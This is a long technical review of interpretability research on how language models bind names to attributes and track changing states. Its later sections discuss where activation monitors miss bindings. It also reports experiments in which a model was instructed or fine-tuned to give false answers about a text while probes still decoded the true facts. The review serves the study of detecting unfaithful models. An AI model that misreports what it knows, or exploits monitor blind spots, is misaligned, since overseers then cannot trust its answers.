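All nine of those models apply rotary position embeddings the same way in every layer. Many newer models vary the position encoding between layers, for example by omitting it from layers that can attend to the whole text. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the copying experiment on 22 models with lists of twenty. The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three in all thirteen models with standard rotary embeddings. In the other nine, which had mixed encodings, the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

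These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same size and training settings. The first used rotary embeddings and full attention in every layer. Restricting half the layers to a short window of nearby words did not reduce the model's reliance on order. Also removing the position encoding from the remaining layers cut the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.30 to 0.14. Even the first model mostly used the lexical mechanism on this task, the one about boxes. Training data can have a similar effect. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the copying test and found that models trained only on text relied on position, while models trained on images mainly matched content.

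Matching on content affects what a per-token feature list could show. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a text that puts a pen in box A and a ball in box Q, and asked which box the ball was in. They replaced the activations at "A" and "Q" with those from a text in which the pen and the ball were swapped. The boxes kept their order, so an order tag would still lead to Q, but the answer should change to A if the activation at "A" now carried information about the ball. This worked about as well as the copying at the last word had, so the activation at a box's letter carries information about its object in a form the model uses.

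Enouen and Galhotra could also decode the object from the activation at its box with about 99% accuracy in each of their small models. A dictionary might therefore list both halves of a pair at one position, such as "tea" and a trace of "Tim", although the trace could be an echo feature that doesn't resemble the feature at "Tim" itself. Feng and Steinhardt found no effect from such a trace, but their text had only two pairs, so the order tags may have been strong enough to hide it.

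### A grid of entities and relations

The texts in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* run over several sentences and give up to four attributes to each of three entities. One of them describes three men and the cities in their lives:

| | Born in | Lives in | Loves | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
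| James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

The researchers number the entities and the relations in the order the text introduces them. Berlin gets the pair [2,2], for the second entity and the second relation, and Detroit gets [1,4]. They generated facts like these in five domains, including jobs, products and family ties, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as 1,000 short stories per domain. Then they ran the stories through Llama3-8B-Instruct and collected the activation at every attribute.

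To look for the two numbers in these activations, the researchers used partial least squares, a method that finds the directions along which two sets of measurements vary together. The two sets were the activations, with 4,096 numbers each, and the index pairs. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. The signal was strongest from about layer 10 to layer 20 of 32, with a peak near layer 15. When the researchers assigned the index pairs at random, the method could no longer predict them.

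The activations form a grid when plotted along the top two directions, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. The grid is partly a product of the method, which searches for directions that match numbers already arranged in a grid. The random-label control shows that the activations do contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

The spacing of the grid doesn't seem to matter much. The method still predicted the indices, though slightly less well, after the researchers replaced 1, 2, 3, 4 with 1, 3, 9, 27 or 1, 5, 30, 100. They conclude that the activations preserve the order of the indices but not their exact values.

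### Moving activations around the grid

For the interventions, the researchers needed a question that the model couldn't answer by matching phrases. If the text includes the sentence "Jose is now living in Berlin", the prompt "Jose is now living in" practically repeats it. So they asked by analogy what goes with Jose, given that Sean goes with Perm. If Perm is where Sean lives, the model has to infer that relation from the example and answer with the place where Jose lives.

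In the first experiment they moved attributes around the grid. Let W be the matrix that turns an activation h into its two grid coordinates, Wh. To move the activation towards a point p on the plane, they changed it to

h* = h + α Wᵀ(p − Wh)

where α sets the size of the step. (The paper gives α as −0.4 for this experiment. In the formula as printed, a negative value would push the activation away from p, so one of the two is probably a slip.) They chose 10,000 points spread evenly over the range of the plane, and for each attribute in 50 texts they recorded the model's score for that attribute as the activation moved from point to point.

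The plane divided into cells, one for each pair of indices. "Berlin" scored highest as the answer to its question when its activation lay in the cell for its entity and relation, and the score fell off smoothly towards the edges. Some domains had cells missing, and the score curves of neighbouring attributes overlapped there. The researchers' explanation is that two dimensions aren't enough to separate every pair. The grid therefore partly simplifies a structure with a few more dimensions.

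They next compared the grid's directions with random ones. The model's accuracy fell steeply as they stretched the activations further along the grid's directions, but adding the same coordinates along random directions had little effect. This rules out the possibility that any small disturbance would confuse the model, but it is a weak test, because most random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions carry little information that the model needs. A stronger test would use directions that encode something else about the attribute, such as which city it is.

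Steering gives better evidence, because we can predict the particular new answer it should produce. The researchers averaged the difference in grid coordinates between activations with one index and those with the next, then added that difference to the activation of a word in the question. Suppose the example in the question pairs a table with Australia, where it was made, and the model correctly answers that a brush was made in China. Moving "Australia" one step along the relation axis should shift the question from where things were made to where they were designed, and the answer from China to France. Moving "brush" one step along the entity axis should instead make the model answer for the next product in the text. The researchers also steered each index separately at the last word of the prompt.

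In all these cases and all five domains, the score of the original answer fell and that of the predicted answer rose. The model probably takes the relation index from the example and the entity index from the name in the question, combines them at the last word, and retrieves the attribute with the same pair. The researchers report changes in scores but not how often the answer flipped, and they searched for the step size that worked best, so these results are harder to compare with Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps, which reversed nearly every answer.

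Qwen3-8B gave similar results throughout. Its middle layers contained the same kind of grid, the sweep produced cells, disturbing the grid reduced accuracy, and steering changed the scores as predicted. In both models, a few attention heads in the middle layers contributed most, and disabling them sharply reduced accuracy.

### Is the grid semantic or merely positional?

The relation index is defined by order, so the grid might record only "second attribute mentioned". *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* concludes that the grid also contains meaning. The researchers wrote texts with four relations per person, some of them alike. In one version, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student, which makes two similar pairs. Other versions had one relation followed by three similar ones, or the reverse.

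Attributes with similar relations lay close together in the grid, and the groupings changed with the version. If the grid recorded only order, the four attributes should have been arranged the same way in every version. A random projection showed the pattern much less clearly. However, words such as "yet" and "but" separate the similar relations from the dissimilar ones in these texts, so the grid may partly reflect that division rather than the relations' meaning.

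The order of words within a sentence matters less than the order in which the text first introduces each relation. If the text gives Brad's birthplace before his current city, current city is the second relation, even if the text later gives Gary's current city before his birthplace. To test this, the researchers left the first entity's description unchanged and shuffled the order of the second and third entities' attributes. Directions fitted to the shuffled texts predicted the indices in the original texts, and vice versa, with an R² of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect prediction). In another test, they fitted the method separately to 13 patterns in which the entities had different sets of relations, and R² stayed at around 0.95.

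The grid carries over less well from one subject to another. Directions fitted to one domain often predicted the indices poorly in another. Predictions improved after the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two domains, but they calculated a separate shift for each cell, so applying the shift requires already knowing which cell an activation belongs to. The paper acknowledges that the shifts may themselves contain index information, since in some cases the shifts alone predicted the indices better than the unshifted activations did. In a set of real documents, the method worked best on those most like its training examples. This would make the grid less useful for monitoring what a model represents, a use the paper also proposes.

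### What happens when the roles are reversed

The two studies are compatible. In both, at the end of the prompt, the model builds a description of the word it needs and uses it to select a word from earlier in the text. Both also find that the description includes order of introduction and something about content. The grid's entity axis is probably the same as the positional index of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. But the grid texts have only three entities, too few to show whether that axis becomes less precise in the middle of a long list, and the analogy questions are designed to discourage word matching. The grid paper leaves open how its mechanism interacts with others.

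Neither study tests reversed roles within one clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues draw the words for each slot from separate lists, so a person can perform pop on a guitar, but the two never swap roles. The model can tell the performer from the instrument by the kind of word alone. Their formula doesn't address the choice between these roles either, because its twenty candidates all come from the same slot.

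In "protect Alice from Bob", both names belong to one group, so the group's number can't distinguish them. The lexical mechanism might store a trace of Alice at "Bob", but that would only link the two names without identifying which one is the threat.

The grid comes closer, because its second axis stands for the relation. One of the five domains lists people's spouses, children, teachers and bosses, so names appear both as entities and as attributes. If Jack taught Eric, "Jack" gets the index of Eric's teacher, which would distinguish the teacher from the pupil. But the researchers didn't compare such a text with one in which Eric taught Jack, and their texts introduce the pupil before the teacher. A test of whether the indices follow the roles or the order of the names would need both versions, and one that mentions the teacher first. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in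 Language Models* lists among its limitations the related question of how a model assigns indices when a word that was an entity later becomes an attribute.

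## Tracking entities as a story changes them

Each text so far stated once where a person lived or what a box held, and that was still true when the question came. If a story moves a key from one box to another, the old sentence remains in the text, and the model has to give precedence to the later one. It could update its record of the boxes as it reads about the move, or it could work out where the key is only when a question requires it.

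### Beakers and boxes

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether BART and T5, two early transformer language models, update their representations of entities as a text describes changes to them. Each text in their main task, Alchemy, lists the coloured liquids in seven beakers ("the second beaker has 2 red"), then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. They trained a linear probe to read each beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that first described it. The probe correctly identified the contents of 75.0% of beakers in BART and 75.5% in T5, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. It seldom got every beaker in a text right (14.3% of the time in T5).

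Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They took two texts with the same opening, but the first beaker was then emptied in one and the second beaker in the other. They copied the activations at the second beaker's opening description from the second text into the first, so the edited activations should represent both beakers as empty. The next instruction T5 generated was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, up from 37.9% without the copying.

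Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed the Alchemy results and found that most of the cases were too easy. The beaker either kept its original contents or ended up empty, which a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" reveals. Only 12.4% of cases required combining a starting state with later changes. The probe was right on 86.8% of the easy cases and 3.1% of the others. They report similar problems in the original paper's other experiments.

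The models also differ in architecture. The part of BART and T5 that Li and colleagues probed reads the whole text in both directions, so the activations at "the second beaker has 2 red" can reflect an instruction three sentences later. In models such as GPT-3 and Llama, attention can't draw on later words, so the activations at an opening description can't reflect changes described after it.

Kim and Schuster designed a stricter test. Seven boxes hold up to three objects each, and twelve operations then put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. After each operation, the model has to complete "Box 1 contains" for every box, and an answer is correct only if it names all the objects in the box and no others. The objects and operations are random, so general knowledge about what belongs where doesn't help. Kim and Schuster compared the models with a baseline that guesses among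 the objects mentioned in the same clauses as the box.

Of the models Kim and Schuster prompted with two worked examples, only GPT-3.5 could track the changes, and its accuracy fell as more operations affected a box. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and two Flan-T5 models could not track them. Kim and Schuster thought GPT-3.5 might have succeeded because it had been trained on a lot of computer code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) tested open models from the Llama 2, DeepSeek and Gemma families on the same task, and its results supported that explanation.

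More recent results are much better, but on an easier kind of question. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tests whether models can tell where an object ended up in short, readable stories in which up to four objects move among up to four places. On the forced-choice version, where a model only had to give the right ending a higher probability than a wrong one, accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect at every level of complexity. Volunteers, who had 40 seconds to read each story, averaged 79.3% on the forced-choice version and 75.3% when they had to produce the answer.

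These scores aren't comparable with those on the boxes task, because guessing between two endings gives 50% accuracy. An object's location may also depend only on the last sentence that moved it, whereas a box's contents depend on everything that went in or out. So a model could do very well on the stories by finding that last sentence, without keeping a running record of where things are.

### The circuit that finds what is in a box

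To see how a model finds such a sentence, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, took the boxes task and removed the operations. Llama-7B read a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", with seven boxes in all, and had to complete "Box F contains the". They used path patching, a form of activation patching that alters only what one component passes to another, to trace the answer back through the model one attention head at a time. This gave a circuit of 72 heads in four groups, listed here in the order in which they act:

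1. The Structure Reader heads act at the box's letter in the list. They collect information from the clause around it.
2. The Position Detector heads act at the same letter in the question. They attend to its earlier occurrence and pick up the position of the object.
3. The Position Transmitter heads carry that position to the last word of the prompt.
4. The Value Fetcher heads, also at the last word, use the position to attend to the object itself and copy it into the output.

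An experiment with two prompts suggests that the middle of the circuit carries position. In the original prompt, three boxes hold a document, a pot and a cross, and the model must name the object in the first box. In the other, the boxes hold a book, a cup and a computer, and the model must name the object in the third. When the researchers copied the output of the position heads from the other prompt into the original, the model tended to answer "cross", the third object in the original list, and not "computer". The evidence for the Structure Readers is weaker, because no such test revealed what they encode. The researchers named them after the words they attend to.

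The circuit is enough to do the task. Llama-7B answered 66% of questions correctly, and its accuracy stayed the same when the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output. Random circuits of the same size scored zero.

They then tested three fine-tuned versions of the model. Vicuna-7B, trained further on conversations with users, scored 67%, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, trained further on arithmetic, both scored 82%. The original 72 heads alone reached 65%, 73% and 72% in these models, so the same circuit accounted for most of each model's accuracy. The full circuits in the two arithmetic models had about 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones, and these heads had the same functions as before.

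To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues copied the output of each group of heads from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B on the same prompt. The Value Fetchers' output raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's level, which is not very surprising because that output is more or less the answer. The Position Transmitters' output also gave a large boost. This result is more informative because it means that fine-tuning had sharpened the signal for where the answer is in the prompt, rather than teaching the model a new method.

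### Pointers and addresses

Four of the five researchers later studied stories about what people believe, in the 2025 paper on lookbacks. Their central idea, the lookback, generalizes what the circuit does. The model copies one piece of information to two later places. One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, ends up at the word where the model needs the payload. An attention head forms a query from the pointer and a key from the address. These match because they come from the same source, so the head brings the payload forward to the pointer.

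Prakash and colleagues suggest a reason for models to learn this. A model processes a story before it receives the question. Working out the answer to every possible question in advance would be wasteful, but storing addresses next to information that might matter takes little computation.

Their stories go like this. Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The instructions say that people have beliefs only about what they did or saw themselves, and that otherwise the answer is "unknown". When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets to "coffee" in five steps:

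1. The activations at the names and containers hold order tags. Bob and the bottle are the first of their kinds, and Carla and the cup are the second.
2. Attention copies these tags to the drinks. "Coffee" now carries the address "second character, second container", with "second drink" as its payload.
3. At the question, the tags for Carla and the cup travel to the last word of the prompt and form a pointer, "second character, second container".
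4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
5. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same tag at "coffee", and the head retrieves the word. This is the answer lookback.

The steps happen in order across the model's 80 layers. The tags are at the names and containers in layers 20 to 34, and at the drinks in layers 33 to 38. The last word holds "second drink" from layer 34 to layer 52, and the drink's name from layer 56 on.

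One experiment behind this account resembles the double swap in Feng and Steinhardt's work. The researchers replaced the activations at the names and containers with ones that carried the opposite tags. When they let the rest of the model recompute, the answer didn't change, because the address and the pointer both changed and still matched. When they held the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink.

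### How Bob's beliefs stay apart from Carla's

A toy version of the match uses two numbers. The first stands for the character and the second for the container, with +1 for the first character or container and −1 for the second. The address at "beer" is (1, 1) and the address at "coffee" is (−1, −1). Multiplying the corresponding numbers in a pointer and an address, then adding the results, gives the match score. A question about Bob and the bottle has the pointer (1, 1), which scores 2 against "beer" and −2 against "coffee", so nearly all the attention goes to "beer". A question about what Bob believes the *cup* contains has the pointer (1, −1), which scores 0 against both. Neither drink matches, and the right answer is "unknown".

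On this account, the model keeps a single set of drinks rather than separate pictures of the restaurant for Bob and Carla. Each drink has an address that includes the person who poured it, and a belief belongs to Bob because only a pointer with his tag will retrieve it. Two further experiments support the idea that the character's tag is part of the match. Changing the tag of the character in the question turned "unknown" into the name of a drink, and so did exchanging the two characters' tags in the story. The paper is less clear about how the model arrives at "unknown", since its pseudocode covers only pointers that match something.

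Other stories add that Bob can see what Carla does. He should now know about the coffee, although the address at "coffee" still has Carla's tag. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this. The sentence about who can see whom gets its own tag, the visibility ID, with one copy staying there as an address and another moving on to the question as a pointer. To test this, they took activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla and copied them into one in which he can't:

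- Copying at the visibility sentence worked only in layers 10 to 23.
- Copying at the question and answer words worked only after layer 31.
- Copying at both places worked from layer 10 onwards, including the layers between, where either one alone had failed.

A lookback predicts this gap. In layers 24 to 31, the address and pointer are already separate but haven't yet been matched, so replacing only one of them leaves a mismatch. The payload's content is less certain, but the researchers suspect it is Carla's order tag. In the toy version, replacing Bob's tag with hers would change the pointer from (1, −1) to (−1, −1), which matches "coffee".

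So the model doesn't seem to represent "Bob believes that the cup contains coffee" until a question requires it. While reading the story, the model stores a drink with Carla's tag and a sentence about who can see whom, and it combines them afterwards.

This is a detailed account of a narrow task. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct is unusually good at these stories, with 95% accuracy without visibility sentences and 92% with them, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 35% and 9%. The researchers found similar patterns in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and preliminary signs of them in BigToM, an existing set of more varied belief stories. But no character ever refills a cup, so the stories don't test what happens to an address when its payload goes out of date.

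### Updating while reading, or assembling at the question

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, restored the operations that change what is in Kim and Schuster's boxes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". They tested Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. By the end of the text, a model that updates as it reads should have a record of all seven boxes, whichever box the question is about, while a model that waits for the question should have a record only of the box in it.

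They trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word of the prompt "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. For objects that the text had mentioned, it was right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the prompt, and it was right nearly 90% of the time (chance was about 50%). A third set easily detected which objects the text had mentioned. The last activation therefore contains the answer and a list of the objects in the story, but no usable record of which box each object is in.

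Tang and colleagues also probed the words of each operation, but couldn't decode the updated contents of the affected boxes there either. The model also didn't apply the operations one at a time as the question passed through its layers. If it had, the probes should have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but both appeared at about the same depth. The researchers conclude that the model gathers everything relevant in parallel once the question has specified a box. The model could still encode the missing information in a form that linear probes can't read, although the probes that succeeded were linear too.

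Adding an object works much like the original description. Path patching found the same four groups of heads, though the two groups nearest the start of the circuit shared few individual heads with their counterparts for the description. To remove an object, by contrast, CodeLlama-13B marks the object's name in the "remove" instruction with a tag that makes the object a less likely answer for every box. This causes no errors in ordinary test items, because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues predicted errors in three situations that the original test didn't include. The table shows how often the removed object wrongly disappeared from the answer.

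| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text says to remove it from Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill; remove the one in Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0; what is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The pills are the clearest case because there is nothing odd about having two pills, whereas a person told to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it might also wonder where the hat is. Erasing the tag at the object's name, in the best single layer, restored the missing object in 73% of CodeLlama-13B's failures with pills and 66% of those with hats. It helped in only 24% of the peach cases, which also depend on getting two operations in the right order.

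The tag also shows that information can be decodable from an activation without the model using it. A probe could read an object's removal more accurately from the activation at the box's number than from the activation at the object's name, but erasing the information at the number had no effect on whether the model left the object out. A feature list with "pill" and "removed" at one word, and no box, would fairly describe what the model uses here, since the model itself has lost the binding.

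Transformers can do better than this when training requires it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained or fine-tuned language models to predict where objects end up after a series of rearrangements. Some of them learned an associative scan, which combines neighbouring rearrangements, then combines the results, until a single rearrangement gives the final order. Others first used a simple parity rule to exclude some of the possible final orders. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models didn't learn either method because the boxes task names every object that moves, so a model can mostly succeed by searching for the name. Kim and Schuster's variant uses the instruction "Move contents of Box N to Box M", which names no objects, so it would be a good test for real updating.

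*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that even when writing out their reasoning, some models tried to separate the updates for each entity and solve them out of order instead of following the story. This is harmless if the updates are steps to the left or right, because their total is the same in any order. It fails when two entities swap places, because each one's new position depends on where the other is at that moment. The weaker models did lose track after swaps.

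### What an early reading would miss

If a model assembles a binding only at the question, a probe or feature dictionary applied before the question won't find it. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), readouts found the individual values instead, in dialogues where a user changes a request partway through. Across 304 such changes and eight models, a readout recovered the old value where the user first gave it with 87% to 90% accuracy, and the new value where it was mentioned with 89% to 94%. A readout of which value was *current* did little better than chance. But when that readout was wrong, three of the larger models still chose correctly 76% to 82% of the time.

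The old value stays readable because later text cannot change the activations at an earlier word. Suppose someone writes "protect Alice from Bob" and, a page later, "I had that backwards, protect Bob from Alice". Whatever the model recorded at the first instruction is still there, so a monitor that reads every position would find evidence of both instructions. To determine which one applies, the monitor would have to work out the effect of the correction separately. Even if it did so correctly, it could be wrong about which instruction the model was using, just as it would be wrong to assume that CodeLlama-13B still had a pill in Box 3.

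The alternative is to ask the model a question and read the activations at the end of the question. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the contents of a box became decodable there, but only for the box in the question. Someone who asks whom the model is protecting may therefore get a clear reading of a binding that didn't exist until they asked, and learn little about other bindings.

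## Probes that decode whole propositions

To read a binding without asking the model about it, a monitor has to find it in the activations at the words of the text. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a method that does this for short passages. The method outputs a list of statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy), each of which pairs an entity with an attribute.

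Earlier probes for facts about a text needed a list of candidate facts in advance. For each beaker, Li and colleagues wrote out every possible state as a sentence ("the second beaker has 2 red"), encoded it with the language model, and used the probe to pick the best candidate. The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of people and things. The passages Feng and colleagues used draw on 60 names, 16 countries, 14 jobs and 41 foods, which makes 4,260 possible statements about where someone lives, what their job is or what they like to eat. Feng and colleagues built statements from parts instead of listing them all, using one direction in activation space for each of the 131 words and one measure of which words belong together.

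### Finding the words

Each passage describes two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food, so decoding it completely yields six propositions. Feng and colleagues filled a template with random choices, then had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the result as a one-paragraph story and translate the story into Spanish. They studied Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions.

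The first part of the method is a set of four domain probes, for names, countries, jobs and foods. At every word position, each probe takes the activation Z from layer 20 of 40 and returns either one value from its list or nothing:

P(Z) = the value i with the largest uᵢ · Z, if that product is above a threshold h; otherwise nothing

The vector uᵢ for Italy is the average activation for Italy minus the average over all the countries. Computing these averages requires knowing which position in a text holds the country. To find it, the researchers compared texts that differed only in the relevant words and used gradients to estimate how much each activation contributed to the change in the model's answer. The information was mostly at the word itself, in the middle layers. For foods, which all had two tokens, it was at the second token.

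The vectors came only from template texts, but the researchers chose the thresholds on a separate set of stories and translations. The later tests on stories and translations therefore do not purely measure transfer from templates.

### Finding what the model matches

The second part of the method decides which name goes with which attribute. The 2023 experiments had shown that names and attributes carry matching tags, but had measured only the difference between one tag and the next. They didn't reveal how a name's tag relates to the tag of its country. Feng and colleagues assume that a matrix H describes the relation, so that

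b_E(j)ᵀ H b_A(k)

is large only when j = k, where b_E(j) is the tag of the j-th name and b_A(k) the tag of the k-th country. They also assume that H ignores the part of each activation that encodes the word itself.

They estimated H from the model's own behaviour:

1. They took a text such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." and erased the pairing by moving both names' tags to the point halfway between them, and both countries' tags likewise. The model could then only guess between the two countries.
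2. They added a small vector x to the activation at "John" and subtracted it from the one at "Mary". They did the same with a vector y at "Spain" and "Singapore".
3. They asked where each person lives and averaged the probabilities of the two right answers. Call this average F(x, y).
4. They computed the second derivative of F with respect to x and y, which measures how far the effect of changing the names depends on the change to the countries.

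Near the starting point, F(x, y) is roughly 0.5 + xᵀHy. Changing only the names has no effect, because the two countries still have the same tag and neither name can match one country better than the other. For example, if x, y and H are single numbers and H is 0.1, F rises to 0.6 when x and y are both 1. F falls to 0.4 when x is 1 and y is −1, because John's tag now matches Singapore's. The second derivative recovers H in both cases.

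The real H has 5,120 rows and columns. A singular value decomposition, H = U S Vᵀ, splits it into pairs of directions, one for names (in U) and one for attributes (in V), and ranks the pairs by how strongly the model matches the two directions. The researchers kept the top 50 pairs and called them the binding subspace.

To check that the model uses this subspace, they took texts about three people and swapped two people's components in it at every layer. The model then exchanged the two people's countries. This worked even for swaps that involved the third person, although the researchers had estimated H from texts about only two people. Swaps in random subspaces of any size did not switch the pairing without also switching the words. The researchers also tried distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for directions where such swaps succeed. Its subspace worked for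 the first two people but not for the second and third. That supports the researchers' concern that a trained subspace would capture only the tags in its training texts, which was why they had avoided one.

The similarity between two activations is

d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

Here UᵀZ gives an activation's 50 coordinates in the binding subspace. The formula multiplies the corresponding coordinates of the two activations, weights each product by the square of its singular value, and adds the results. Both activations come from layer 15.

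The formula uses U, the directions for names, on both sides. Feng and colleagues suspect this works because a name and its attribute have the same tag at around layer 15, and the attribute's tag changes later, before the model reads it at around layer 30. They didn't test this explanation directly, and they justify the choice by how well the probes work.

### From two people to six statements

In one of the template texts, Carol is a secretary who lives in Italy and likes apples, and Samuel is a cleaner who lives in Japan and likes salmon. The text states each fact in its own short sentence. The name probe finds Carol and Samuel, and the other probes find two countries, two foods and two jobs. The method then matches each of these six attributes to the name with the highest similarity.

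With invented numbers, let the binding subspace have two dimensions, with weights of 4 and 1. Carol's coordinates are (1, 1) and Samuel's are (−1, 1). If Italy is at (0.8, 0.5), its similarity to Carol is 4 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.7, and its similarity to Samuel is −3.2 + 0.5 = −2.7. The rest follow in the same way:

| Attribute | Coordinates | Similarity to Carol | Similarity to Samuel | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
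| Italy | (0.8, 0.5) | 3.7 | −2.7 | LivesIn(Carol, Italy) |
| Japan | (−0.9, 0.6) | −3.0 | 4.2 | LivesIn(Samuel, Japan) |
| apples | (0.7, 0.4) | 3.2 | −2.4 | LikesToEat(Carol, apples) |
| salmon | (−0.6, 0.5) | −1.9 | 2.9 | LikesToEat(Samuel, salmon) |
| secretary | (0.5, 0.6) | 2.6 | −1.4 | WorksAs(Carol, secretary) |
| cleaner | (−0.8, 0.3) | −2.9 | 3.5 | WorksAs(Samuel, cleaner) |

In these passages, a country is always where someone lives and a food is always something someone likes, so the method infers the relation from the kind of attribute. No probe detects phrases such as "lives in" or "works as". The method also assigns every attribute it detects to someone. If a passage mentioned that Carol was afraid of flying to Italy, and the probes detected both "Carol" and "Italy", the list of propositions would include LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

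### How accurate the lists are

Feng and colleagues used two scores. Exact match is the share of passages for which the probe's list is completely right. The Jaccard index, which is more lenient, is the number of statements on both the probe's list and the correct list divided by the number on either list. A list that swaps the two people's countries has four right statements and two wrong ones, and scores 4/8, or 0.5.

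To get a reference for good performance, they asked the model about each person and attribute in turn and allowed only answers from the word lists. They also ran the probes with other subspaces in place of their own. Each cell gives the exact-match score, then the Jaccard index.

| Method | Template | Story | Spanish story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional probes | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.55 / 0.90 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
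| Asking the model | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.40 / 0.78 |
| 50 dimensions from distributed alignment search | 0.00 / 0.35 | 0.01 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.34 |
| 50 random dimensions | 0.00 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.29 |

The bottom row shows how the method performs without binding information. A list that has all six attributes but assigns three to the wrong person scores 3/9, or 0.33. The domain probes are the same in every version, so the rise from 0.33 to 0.99 on template texts comes entirely from the binding subspace.

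Much of the shortfall in exact match on the stories and translations comes from the probes misidentifying individual words. The food probe found exactly the right foods in 85% of the stories and 58% of the translations, and the job probe found the right jobs in 88% and 74%. If the four probes made their errors independently, all four would be right for about 68% of the stories and 35% of the translations. No method of pairing could then score higher than that, and pairing errors would account for the smaller part of the shortfall.

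Adding a phrase or clause between the name and the country ("Alice, a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants, lives in Germany") did not reduce the probes' accuracy. Changing the order of the names and countries sometimes did. The probes still worked on "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively" and on "The former lives in France. The latter lives in Germany." When the second person's country came first ("The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France."), exact match dropped to 44%. Random pairing would give 25%, and pairing purely by order would give 0%, so the subspace seems to contain both the order and the real pairing. In 78% of the failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person, and requiring a different person for each country raised exact match to 76%.

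The model itself may be partly responsible. For "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", prompting the model failed almost completely, because it tended to give "Alice" as both the first and the second name. The probes did about as well as on the other reversed text. These results fit the evidence that the tags mainly record order of mention. They also show why the probes are difficult to use as a monitor. Feng and colleagues score the lists against the text, and a mismatch can mean either that the probe decoded the model's state incorrectly or that the model represented the text incorrectly.

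### When the model's answers depart from the text

The probes are most useful where the model understands a passage but misreports it. Feng and colleagues created three situations of this kind.

In the first, an instruction before the passage told the model to answer falsely. When asked, the model then gave a completely correct list for only 7% of the template texts, but the probes still got 98% of them right. The probes' scores on stories and translations hardly changed either.

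In the second, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as a stand-in for hidden tampering. The model's own answers scored zero on both measures. The probes still recovered most of the statements, but the fine-tuning made them somewhat less accurate. Their Jaccard index fell from 0.78 to 0.68 and their exact match from 0.26 to 0.09.

Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often build a faithful internal model of a text even when their answers are unfaithful to it. The experiments show that the correct pairings are still present in these cases, but not that the model treats the corresponding statements as true, because a model also needs the correct pairing to reliably avoid the right answer. Detecting a false answer also requires comparing the propositions the probes decode with the model's answer.

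The third situation was about stereotypes. A text might place a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then add that the person in Singapore is male and the one in Canada is female. To work out that the CEO is female, the model has to connect the two facts about Canada. Feng and colleagues measured how similar "CEO" was to each gender word and compared the result with the model's answer to a direct question. They reversed the order of the last two sentences in half the texts, so that order alone wouldn't give the answer.

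Both methods did worse when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the drop was much smaller for the similarity measure. Feng and colleagues infer that bias enters both when the model binds the words and when it answers.

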